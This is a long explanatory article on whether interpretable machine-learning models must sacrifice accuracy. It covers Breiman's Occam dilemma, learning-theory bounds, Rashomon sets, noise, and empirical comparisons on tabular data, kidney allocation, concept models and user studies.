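Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since hardly anyone could work out why 100 trees voted as they did. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

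The US military research agency DARPA later drew the same idea as a chart. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented it to researchers considering applying for the agency's funding. The chart compared methods by prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees at the opposite end. Gunning labelled it "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea and didn't plot measurements. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) used the chart to illustrate what "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021) presented a version that was also marked "notional".

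Rudin and colleagues replied in 2021 that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". Their claim covers the whole process of building a model, in which people who can read the model find and fix faults in the data. They concede that making a model sparser, so that it uses fewer features or rules, almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the model is already very small.

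Part of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman had only linear models and CART trees in mind, while she includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Her definition includes generalized additive models, which, unlike linear models, can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

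Rudin also points out that Breiman heard this objection at the time. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, wrote a published comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception.

### How limited data can favour the readable model

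*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses the tradeoff without defining interpretability. It supposes that someone has judged every model in a large set $H$ to be interpretable or not, without using the training data. The interpretable models form a smaller set, $H_I$. For example, $H$ could be all decision trees and $H_I$ the trees with at most eight leaves.

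Let $R(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ is wrong about a new case. Training picks the model $\hat{h}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. Its error has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model, which happens because the training cases are only a sample.

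Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't reduce the approximation error, since every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$:

$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h)$$

But it may reduce the estimation error. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be a model's error on the training cases, and let $h^*$ be the model in $H$ with the lowest true error. Training chose $\hat{h}$ over $h^*$, so $\hat{R}(\hat{h}) \le \hat{R}(h^*)$. It follows that

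$$R(\hat{h}) - R(h^*) \;\le\; \big[R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}(\hat{h})\big] + \big[\hat{R}(h^*) - R(h^*)\big] \;\le\; 2\max_{h \in H}\big|R(h) - \hat{R}(h)\big|$$

The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the set. Removing models from the set leaves fewer that could have a low training error by chance, so the largest gap can't grow. This can lower the upper bound on the estimation error, but the error itself can stay the same or rise.

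The gap depends on how flexible the set of models is and how much data there is. With high probability, and ignoring constants, it is at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $d$ is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which models in the set can give every possible combination of yes/no answers. Suppose a bank uses rules of the form "refuse anyone with more than $t$ late payments". By changing $t$, it can refuse or approve any single applicant. But if one applicant has one late payment and another has four, no such rule refuses the first and approves the second. This set therefore has a VC dimension of 1, while large trees or neural networks can have a very high one.

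Some invented error rates show how the best choice can change with the amount of data.

| | All models | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.12 + 0.03 = **0.15** |
| Much data | 0.10 + 0.01 = **0.11** | 0.12 + 0.005 = 0.125 |

The first term in each sum is the approximation error, which is two points higher for the interpretable models however much data the bank has. With little data, the larger set's estimation error, the loss from picking the wrong model, is higher than the interpretable set's by more than two points. If both estimation errors in the top row shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, the two sets would tie at 0.132 once the bank had 6.25 times as much data.

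The limit on estimation error can also shrink faster for the larger set. When a set contains a nearly perfect model, the limit can shrink in proportion to $d/m$ instead of $\sqrt{d/m}$. Suppose the larger set has a VC dimension of 100 and contains such a model, while the interpretable set has a VC dimension of 10 and doesn't. With 10,000 cases, and again ignoring constants, the limits are 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the larger set and $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}$ ≈ 0.03 for the interpretable one. The interpretable set could then do worse on both parts of the error.

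Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. Restricting the choice to interpretable models improves accuracy when data are scarce and one of those models is nearly as good as the best model overall, but lowers it when data are plentiful and the best interpretable model is clearly worse.

### When a readable model exists but is hard to find

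Training doesn't always find the best model in a set, because the search can take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with three-term DNF formulas, which are rules such as "refuse anyone who has (late payments and a short history) or (high credit use and no savings) or (a past default and many recent inquiries)". Each group of conditions in parentheses is a term, and an applicant who meets every condition in any one term is refused.

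Suppose the bank records $n$ yes/no facts about each applicant, and some easily read rule of this form predicts every default correctly. Unless RP = NP, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and RP is a class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of random choices. Most computer scientists think the two classes are different.

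The bank can get around this by writing the rule in another form:

$$A \lor B \lor C = \bigwedge_{a \in A,\, b \in B,\, c \in C} (a \lor b \lor c)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\bigwedge$ means that every clause must hold, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the three groups. Each clause takes one condition from each group, such as "late payments or high credit use or a past default". With two conditions in each group, the rule becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses.

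A rule in this form is easy to learn. The computer starts with every possible three-condition clause and crosses out any that is false for an applicant who defaulted. The remaining clauses, taken together, predict every training case correctly. But 20 true-or-false facts give 40 possible conditions, and so 40³ = 64,000 starting clauses, and the final rule may still contain thousands. Learning the rule also takes more data, because the number of cases that guarantees a good result grows with $n^3$ instead of $n$.

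The new form can express every decision the readable form can, so the readable form's only disadvantage is that it is hard to find. This is a worst-case result, and real datasets are often easier. Rudin reports that current algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

She also thinks Breiman blamed decision trees for the faults of CART, which chooses one question at a time and can miss better trees. On a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues found that a 16-leaf CART tree classified about 69% of new cases correctly, while a nine-leaf tree from an algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size classified about 73% correctly. Some of the gap between trees and forests in Breiman's table may therefore come from a poor search.

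### Many models with nearly the same error

Breiman also noticed that very different models often have almost the same error, an observation Rudin now uses against his dilemma. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the best. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

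Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a formal definition. Let $F$ be a set of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{set}}(F, \theta) = \big\{ f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \big\}$$

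and the Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to it:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{ratio}}(F, \theta) = \frac{|\hat{R}_{\text{set}}(F, \theta)|}{|F|}$$

Suppose a bank considers 100,000 trees, and the best one misclassifies 26% of past applicants. With a margin of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 27%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 trees qualify, the Rashomon ratio is 1%. For infinite sets, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

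If many models are accurate, some of them may be simple. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 trees are simple, and simple trees are as likely to be accurate as any others. The chance that the Rashomon set contains at least one simple tree is over 99% if the set contains 1% of all the trees, about 39% if it contains 0.1%, and about 5% if it contains 0.01%. Semenova and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but they admit that it is artificial to assume simple models are scattered at random. The proof also concerns the *true* Rashomon set, which depends on errors in future cases, so nobody can check whether it is large enough.

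Their other argument uses closeness instead of random scattering. Two models are close if their outputs are similar. The argument assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and that the loss is smooth, so models with similar outputs have similar losses. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of radius $\delta$, it must also contain the simple model near the ball's centre. If it contains four balls that don't overlap, there are at least four simple, accurate models.

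The assumption of closeness is plausible for some pairs of classes. For example, a shallow tree can approximate a deep one if the questions further down change few predictions. But Semenova and colleagues say that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest checking instead whether very different methods reach similar accuracy on the same data. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable model.

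This sign appears in the FICO lending data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared models with similar accuracy and found that they relied on different features. Scrambling the external risk rating raised the loss of boosted trees (many small trees added together) by 18% and that of a linear model by 2%. Scrambling the measure of revolving credit use raised the loss of the boosted trees by 3% and that of the linear model by 23%.

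### From noisy outcomes to simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) think that one reason so many models are equally good is noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the features can't predict. For example, two loan applicants may have identical records, but one of them loses a job and defaults. The researchers describe four steps that lead from noise to simple, accurate models.

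The path starts with the claim that noise makes a model's loss more variable. In the basic version, each outcome flips with probability $\rho$, which is below one half and the same for everyone. A model that was wrong with probability $e$ is then wrong with probability

$$e' = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = e + \rho(1 - 2e)$$

If the model was wrong 10% of the time and 20% of outcomes flip, its error rises to 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.26. The variance of a loss that is either 0 or 1 is $e'(1-e')$, so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The researchers prove that variance also rises under some less uniform kinds of noise.

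Higher variance then makes training results a less reliable guide to future ones. For every model in the true Rashomon set, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \;\le\; \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{N}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

$L(f)$ is the expected loss on new cases, $n$ is the number of training cases, $N$ is the number of models in the true Rashomon set, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the square-root term grows by about 46%, even if $N$ stays the same. This step assumes that the set of models is finite, that the training cases are independent, and that a higher limit on the gap between training and future loss means a larger gap in practice. The last assumption is likely to hold but doesn't follow from the proof.

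The third step depends on the analyst, who has to test models on held-out data, notice that the complex ones do badly, and switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation, a standard way of testing on held-out data, to choose the depth of a CART tree. As they added more noise, cross-validation chose shallower trees.

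Finally, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. Allowing one more level of questions creates a huge number of new trees, and most of them are bad. The proof covers full trees on yes/no features. It assumes that every leaf of an accurate tree gets clearly more training cases right than wrong, and that some features are too uninformative to produce an accurate tree on their own. On 19 datasets, the ratio also fell as the researchers allowed more complex trees or linear models. They argue that with so many good models in the simpler class, one of them may be even simpler, if the closeness assumption holds again.

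A high Rashomon ratio doesn't guarantee accuracy, because it compares models only with the best in their own class. A class of two equally useless models has a ratio of 100%. So the case for the simple models' accuracy depends on the third step, in which the analyst finds that the simpler class does at least as well on held-out data. The simpler class benefits from lower estimation error, as in the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues.

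Noise also brings models closer together in accuracy. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and a simpler one 12%. If 20% of outcomes then flip, their errors rise to 26% and 27.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. With a margin of 1.5 points, the simpler model enters the true Rashomon set only after the flips. In experiments on 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that adding noise to the outcomes increased the average number of trees in the Rashomon set. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

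### Where the argument weakens

The argument that noise leads to simple models barely applies to tasks with almost no noise. If a photo shows a chair, the right label is always "chair". Rudin thinks this difference in noise is why enormous neural networks dominate computer vision and language but do no better than simpler methods on noisy tabular data.

Breiman's table fits this explanation fairly well. On letter recognition, where a letter's identity is rarely in doubt, the forest made about a quarter as many mistakes as the tree. On the diabetes data, where both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time, the forest was barely more accurate. The glass data fit less well, since both methods made many mistakes but the forest was still much better. However, that dataset has only 214 cases, and too little data can cause a high error rate, just as noise can.

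Low noise doesn't always make simple models worse. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has clear labels, yet Rudin and colleagues note that almost every method does well on it. They give it as an example of data whose classes are far apart, so many different boundaries can separate them.

The amount of noise also depends on what the bank records. Breiman explains that "noise" is usually the effect of variables that nobody measured. A default may look random given 23 facts from a credit file, but less so given every transaction in the applicant's bank account. With much richer data, a complex model could find patterns that were previously invisible, which could weaken the argument for a simple model. Having more cases could also weaken it, even with the same features. With 100 times as many, the square-root term above would be a tenth as large, all else equal, so the analyst would have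 less reason to switch to a simpler class.

Even when outcomes are noisy, a simple model can be much less accurate if it is a poor match for the pattern in the data. Suppose the pattern from the tree-cutting example decides who defaults: applicants with a short credit history and many accounts, or a long history and few. A tree with two levels of questions predicts this perfectly, but the best linear model gets only three of the four equally common combinations right, so it is wrong 25% of the time. If 20% of outcomes now flip at random, the tree's error is 20% and the linear model's is 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 35%. The gap has narrowed from 25 points to 15, which is still too large to ignore. The small tree is both accurate and readable here, so whether the bank has to give up accuracy for interpretability depends on which kind of simple model it tries.

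There is also a gap between the two theories, because most of the results on noise are about counting yes/no mistakes, while the closeness argument needs a smooth loss. A count of mistakes isn't smooth, since a tiny change in an applicant's score can turn an approval into a refusal. In 2023, Semenova and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to extend their results to other common losses for yes/no predictions. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they don't prove that an accurate simple model always exists for noisy data.

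### Simplifying a model that someone has already chosen

A bank that fits a surrogate to its black box trains it on the black box's own outputs, which contain no noise. The bank can also generate as many of them as it likes, so the estimation error can become very small. What remains is the approximation error:

$$\min_{g \in G} \Pr\big[g(X) \ne f(X)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $G$ is the set of readable models. Unless some model in $G$ gives essentially the same answers as the black box, this error is above zero, and more data can't reduce it. Rudin and colleagues explain that noiseless labels from a complicated function can make the Rashomon set extremely small. A surrogate has to match the black box, while a bank that trains on real outcomes can choose any accurate model.

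Suppose the black box has learned the true pattern perfectly, and 26% of outcomes differ from that pattern at random. The black box is then wrong about 26% of applicants. A surrogate that disagrees with it about 10% of applicants has a fidelity of 90%, and its error on real outcomes is 0.10 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 30.8%. Simplifying lowers fidelity by 10 points but accuracy by only 4.8 points, because the surrogate is sometimes right by luck when it disagrees with the black box. If the black box had learned some false patterns, the loss of accuracy could be even smaller, or zero.

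The belief in a general tradeoff may come partly from work on approximating black boxes, where simplification does reduce accuracy. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues suggested that surveys of explainable AI overlook the possibility of accurate, readable models because the field is built on such approximations. DARPA's programme included approximation as one of its three strategies, alongside readable models and neural networks designed to learn more explainable features.

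### What "simple" means in these theorems

None of these results shows that people would understand the simple models. In the theorems, a class is simpler if it contains fewer models or has a lower value on a mathematical measure such as the VC dimension. The random-scattering argument would work equally well if the 500 "simple" trees were chosen at random and could each be as deep as the rest.

The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues is just as general, since their inequalities hold for any subset of models. One of their examples is a set of image classifiers whose heatmaps look sensible to a group of people. The inequalities would apply even though this set is selected for plausibility, with no check on whether the heatmaps are faithful to the classifiers.

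Small models are often easier to read, but not always. Rudin and colleagues point out that an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be very sparse but not easy to understand. For loans, they suggest that several small models, covering factors such as credit history length and past defaults, may be better than a single tiny one. In experiments with people, Fürnkranz and colleagues found no preference for shorter rules, and Lage and colleagues found that a shorter set of rules can take longer to use. Even if a theorem guaranteed the bank an accurate tree with eight leaves, the bank would still have to find out whether its loan officers could understand it.

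## What happens to the tradeoff when it is measured

No one can work out from theory how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a readable model, so researchers have trained readable and black-box models on the same data and compared their accuracy. On tabular data, where each case is a row of facts such as income and account age, the loss is usually small and often zero. The loss can be larger when the model must be very small, or when accuracy on a few hard cases matters more than average accuracy.

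### Accuracy on tabular data

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (2023) summarizes a study in which Goethals and Martens compared readable models with black boxes on nearly 100 public datasets. On almost 70% of them, from bankruptcy prediction to medical diagnosis, a readable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. On the other 30% or so, the readable model was less accurate, but these percentages don't show by how much. The article recommends building a simple model first and using it unless the black box is clearly better.

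How often a readable model matches the accuracy of a less readable one depends on what counts as readable. INSEAD Knowledge puts the limit of human comprehension at about seven rules or nodes. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, focused on generalized additive models, which have one curve per feature and so can have dozens. They found strong evidence against a tradeoff. A bank that accepts additive models as readable will therefore tend to find a smaller tradeoff than one that allows only about seven rules.

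*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tested nine readable methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets, and seven for yes/no predictions on another 79. The results show how much the choice of readable model matters, but because the study included no black boxes, they can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead of one.

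When the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, the methods ranked in a clear order. Explainable boosting machines did best. These are generalized additive models that build each feature's curve from many small trees and can add effects for pairs of features. A group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came second. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods did worst. A researcher who compares a black box only with linear regression could therefore report a large accuracy gap that is partly due to a weak choice of interpretable model.

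The methods had no stable ranking on yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. Boosting machines had a slight lead and one simple method, naive Bayes, did badly, but the others' results overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict how well the methods would do on a dataset from its characteristics, such as its size. These characteristics explained 64% of the variation between datasets when the task was to predict a quantity, but only 28% for yes/no tasks. A bank therefore has little choice but to train several readable models on its own data and compare them.

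Unequal effort in setting up the models can also create a gap in accuracy. Kraus and colleagues introduced a new additive model and reported that it could beat explainable boosting machines. Billa and colleagues later found the opposite. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which prevented the boosting machines from using pairs of features. A gap can also appear when researchers tune a black box carefully and leave the interpretable model on default settings, or the other way round.

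Sometimes the drawback of a smaller model is the computing time needed to train it. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary decision trees with trees from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. The ordinary trees were only slightly more accurate. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. The extra time would hardly matter to a bank that retrains its model once a year.

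### Predicting from similar past cases

Tabular foundation models are among the most accurate black boxes for this kind of data. Their developers train a neural network in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets, and the network can then make predictions for a new dataset without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made one of these networks, TabICL, partly readable. They replaced its last step with a weighted average of past outcomes:

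$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past applicant $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for applicants whom the network treats as similar to the new one. If five past applicants each have a weight of 0.2 and three of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 60%, and a loan officer can look up the five files.

This is practical only if a few cases carry most of the weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure that with perplexity:

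$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log w_i\Big)$$

Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, and 1,000 equal weights give 1,000. The table shows average results on 55 datasets with yes/no outcomes.

| Version | Accuracy | Perplexity, as a share of past cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 variants | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, single | 83.05% | – |
| TabICL, retrained in the same way as the readable versions | 82.91% | – |
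| Readable, weights fall smoothly with distance | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| Readable, equal weights on a tuned number of neighbours | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| Readable, equal weights on five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The first two readable versions are almost as accurate as the network retrained in the same way. But for a bank with 10,000 past applicants, 11.89% is 1,189 files, more than anyone will read for one decision. Using only five neighbours makes the prediction easy to inspect but lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points, to 1.6 points below the retrained network. Giving every past case the same weight would be right about 70% of the time, so the five-neighbour version keeps roughly seven eighths of the network's improvement over that baseline.

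Miftachov and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between their tuned readable versions and the original foundation models. Their test compared 14 methods at once, including boosted trees, and two methods' average ranks had to differ by 2.68 places to count as significant. The average ranks of the TabICL versions differed by at most 1.80 places (4.95 to 6.75), so the test could easily have missed a small real loss.

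The network that decides which applicants are similar also remains a black box. An applicant could learn that three of the five people most similar to her defaulted, without learning why the network considered them similar. In one check on diabetes data, the patients the network selected as similar resembled the original patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. This is reassuring, but it too relies on judging whether the network's choices seem plausible.

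### A small average loss in the hardest cases

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. The usual procedure is to offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but the organ deteriorates in the meantime. The organizations that place kidneys can skip the order to save time, but then they pass over people higher on the list. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a readable system to identify kidneys for which skipping the order may be justified. It predicts whether someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

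Let $p$ be the probability of such an early acceptance. The researchers assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the usual order, and a loss of 0.5 to skipping the order needlessly. The expected loss is $1-p$ for keeping the order and $0.5p$ for skipping it, so keeping the order is better when $p$ is above 2/3.

The system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for $p$. If the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3, the rule recommends an action; otherwise it abstains. If the tree and the forest rules both abstain, or if they contradict each other, the system flags the kidney for review. In the study, XGBoost, a black-box model of boosted trees, replaced the reviewer.

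On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost was right 81.5% of the time and the readable system 80.2%, a gap of 1.4 points before rounding. The readable system used XGBoost for 6.5% of these decisions, but the gap on the remaining kidneys was also about 1.4 points, spread very unevenly.

| Who recommended an action | Share of kidneys | Readable system right | XGBoost right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules, in agreement | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
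| Tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

For about four fifths of the kidneys, the readable rules added almost no decision cost. The 14% on which only one set of rules made a recommendation accounted for about two thirds of the additional decision cost. XGBoost also did worse on those kidneys than on the ones the system passed to a human reviewer. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the outcomes for those kidneys may be more random. The readable system might do better if it passed them to the reviewer too, but the reviewer would then have about three times as many kidneys to consider.

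A gap of 1.4 points can still matter. Among kidneys below the 85% mark on a standard risk index, 2,738 had gone unused. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of these for faster placement, and the readable system flagged 1,920, which is 159 fewer. Nobody knows how many of those 159 would have been transplanted if flagged.

### Images and language

A short formula based on pixels would explain little, so designers of readable image models often use concepts instead. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that people can name, such as grey hair or a beard, and then uses only those features to predict something else, such as whether the person is young. The model loses accuracy if the chosen features leave out anything relevant. Many designers therefore add a side channel, which passes the model extra image information with no agreed meaning.

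Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much such models depend on the side channel. They switch it off by replacing its content with something unrelated to the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \Pr\big[\text{prediction with side channel} = \text{prediction without it}\big]$$

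If switching it off changes the prediction for 30 images out of 100, the score is 70%. As with fidelity, the score can be high just because a model makes the same prediction for nearly every input.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts (the digits themselves) contained everything they needed. When Debot and Marra penalized reliance on the side channel during training, some models learned to add the digits accurately without it, so training only for accuracy had made those models less readable for no benefit.

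Other models did have a tradeoff. If the last step is a simple linear formula, it can't combine the digits in the way the task requires, so the model is either readable but inaccurate, or accurate because of the side channel. Models with a neural network as the last step avoided this tradeoff, but people can only know which concepts such a model uses, not how it combines them. A model that uses logic rules for the last step did better. After Debot and Marra changed how it learns its rules, it was almost perfectly accurate on this task and hardly needed the side channel.

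On photos of celebrities, where the concepts were incomplete, reducing reliance on the side channel generally lowered accuracy, though the first part of the reduction could have little effect. One model with a linear last step was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it, and with the penalty its largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The study had no human participants, so its scores measure what information the model uses but not whether people would understand the model better.

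Debot and Marra leave language for future work. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a black box may be the only feasible option for some applications, including face recognition and generative tools such as ChatGPT. In those cases researchers have no readable model of similar ability to compare with the black box, so they can't express the tradeoff as a difference in accuracy.

### One comparison, seven accuracy scores

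The size of the tradeoff also depends on how researchers score accuracy. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three types of black box with four types of readable model on two public problems. The models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. They also predicted which of about 21,600 homes near Seattle had sold for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which homes to inspect. The school and the assessors could each handle only 25% of cases.

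The table gives the best score for each kind of model. Precision is the share of selected cases that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant cases that are selected. F1 combines precision and recall for the model's ordinary yes/no predictions. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random relevant case above a random irrelevant one.

| Score | Education: black box | Education: readable | Housing: black box | Housing: readable |
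|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision in the top 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Recall in the top 10% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Recall in the top 25% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The tradeoff is one point in both problems when measured by accuracy, but the readable models are slightly ahead on AUC. Precision in the top 25%, the score that Bell and colleagues consider most relevant to policy, shows no tradeoff in education and a seven-point tradeoff in housing.

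That seven-point gap is doubtful, however. About a quarter of the homes sold for at least $645,000, and the assessors' list also covers a quarter of the homes. Precision and recall therefore divide the same number of correct selections by nearly the same total, about 5,400, and should be almost equal. The random forest has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.77, but XGBoost, which produced the gap, has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77. Either the paper's method of calculating precision affects the models differently, or one of the figures is wrong. Measured by recall, the gap is three points, or roughly 160 homes instead of 380.

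The best readable model also changes from row to row. Among the readable models for housing, the decision tree had the highest precision in the top 25% but the lowest accuracy. The assessors would have to pick one model, and it wouldn't have all the scores in the readable column.

The education data had a flaw that could hide a tradeoff. Two features, absences and past failures, included information from the year the models were supposed to predict. Bell and colleagues think this did no harm because it helped both the simple models and the black boxes. But if this information made the task easy enough for a simple model to do well, it could also have left the black boxes less room to do better.

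### Testing whether readable models are easier to understand

Most accuracy comparisons treat a model as interpretable because of its type. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with 168 people who worked in school education and 168 in real estate. Each person saw one readable model and one black box, in random order. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula with a cutoff. The black box was a random forest, which some people saw with a SHAP chart for the case at hand. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

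For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or home. Then, for another student or home, they named the feature that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

Participants did about as well with black boxes as with readable models on both tasks, with no statistically significant differences. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as readable models. But the totals combine very different results. When people in the housing study predicted the output, those with the bare black box or the linear formula did significantly worse than those with the tree, while those with the black box and SHAP did slightly better. In the education study, no model differed significantly from the tree on this task.

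The second task went badly for trees.

| What participants saw | Education: named first-year grade | Housing: gave the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 30 of 76 (39%) |
| Linear formula | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Black box without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |

In the housing task, people given the tree were divided among three features: 30 chose living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground, and 20 chose the house's grade. So at most 39% of them were right, whichever feature was the correct answer. Bell and colleagues report that people often picked the feature in the tree's first question, or one near the end of a branch, even though they had already been shown how important each feature was.

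In a decision tree, a feature that appears further down in several branches can have more influence overall than the feature at the top. People understandably mistake the top feature for the most influential one, since its question comes first and applies to every case. A tree makes a single prediction easy to trace but doesn't show which features matter most, so a loan officer and an auditor might reasonably disagree about whether it is readable.

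The question may have added to the errors. Participants saw one student or home but had to name the feature that mattered most in the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people instead named the one that mattered most for that student or home.

People in both studies rated the readable models as significantly more confusing than the black boxes. In the housing study, they also felt they understood the readable models less. The paper's discussion reports no difference on any of the four measures, which contradicts its own statistics. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did after their apartment-price experiments. In the education study, people who felt confused were worse at predicting the output, except with the bare black box. But they rated their confusion after the tasks, so trouble with the tasks may have caused it.

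The results are also weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally understandable, because there were few answers to compare. Each person did each task once per model, which gave 160 answers for each kind of model in each study. At that size, a difference has to be roughly 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. In education, 92% of people with a black box named first-year grade, against 86% with a readable model, and this gap was not significant. Either kind of model could have a moderate advantage that the studies were too small to detect.

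Participants who saw the black box without SHAP still saw the overall importance of each feature. The screen shaded the more important features darker, so they could answer the second task by finding the darkest row. The study therefore compared readable models with black boxes that already came with a post-hoc explanation, and it didn't test whether that explanation was faithful.

The models that people saw were not always the most accurate ones. In education, the random forest and the linear model had the same accuracy, 0.87, and the same precision in the top 25%, 0.70. In housing, the forest and the decision tree both had a precision of 0.78. XGBoost produced the seven-point gap that appeared to be worth the loss of readability, but no participant saw XGBoost, so the study can't show whether people would have understood it.

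### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

Even when models really do differ in accuracy, people don't necessarily have to choose between good decisions and understanding. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) objects to starting from a chart of models and debating only which value should take priority. He argues that a tradeoff between two scores becomes a conflict of values only under further assumptions about what the scores measure and how people will use the model.

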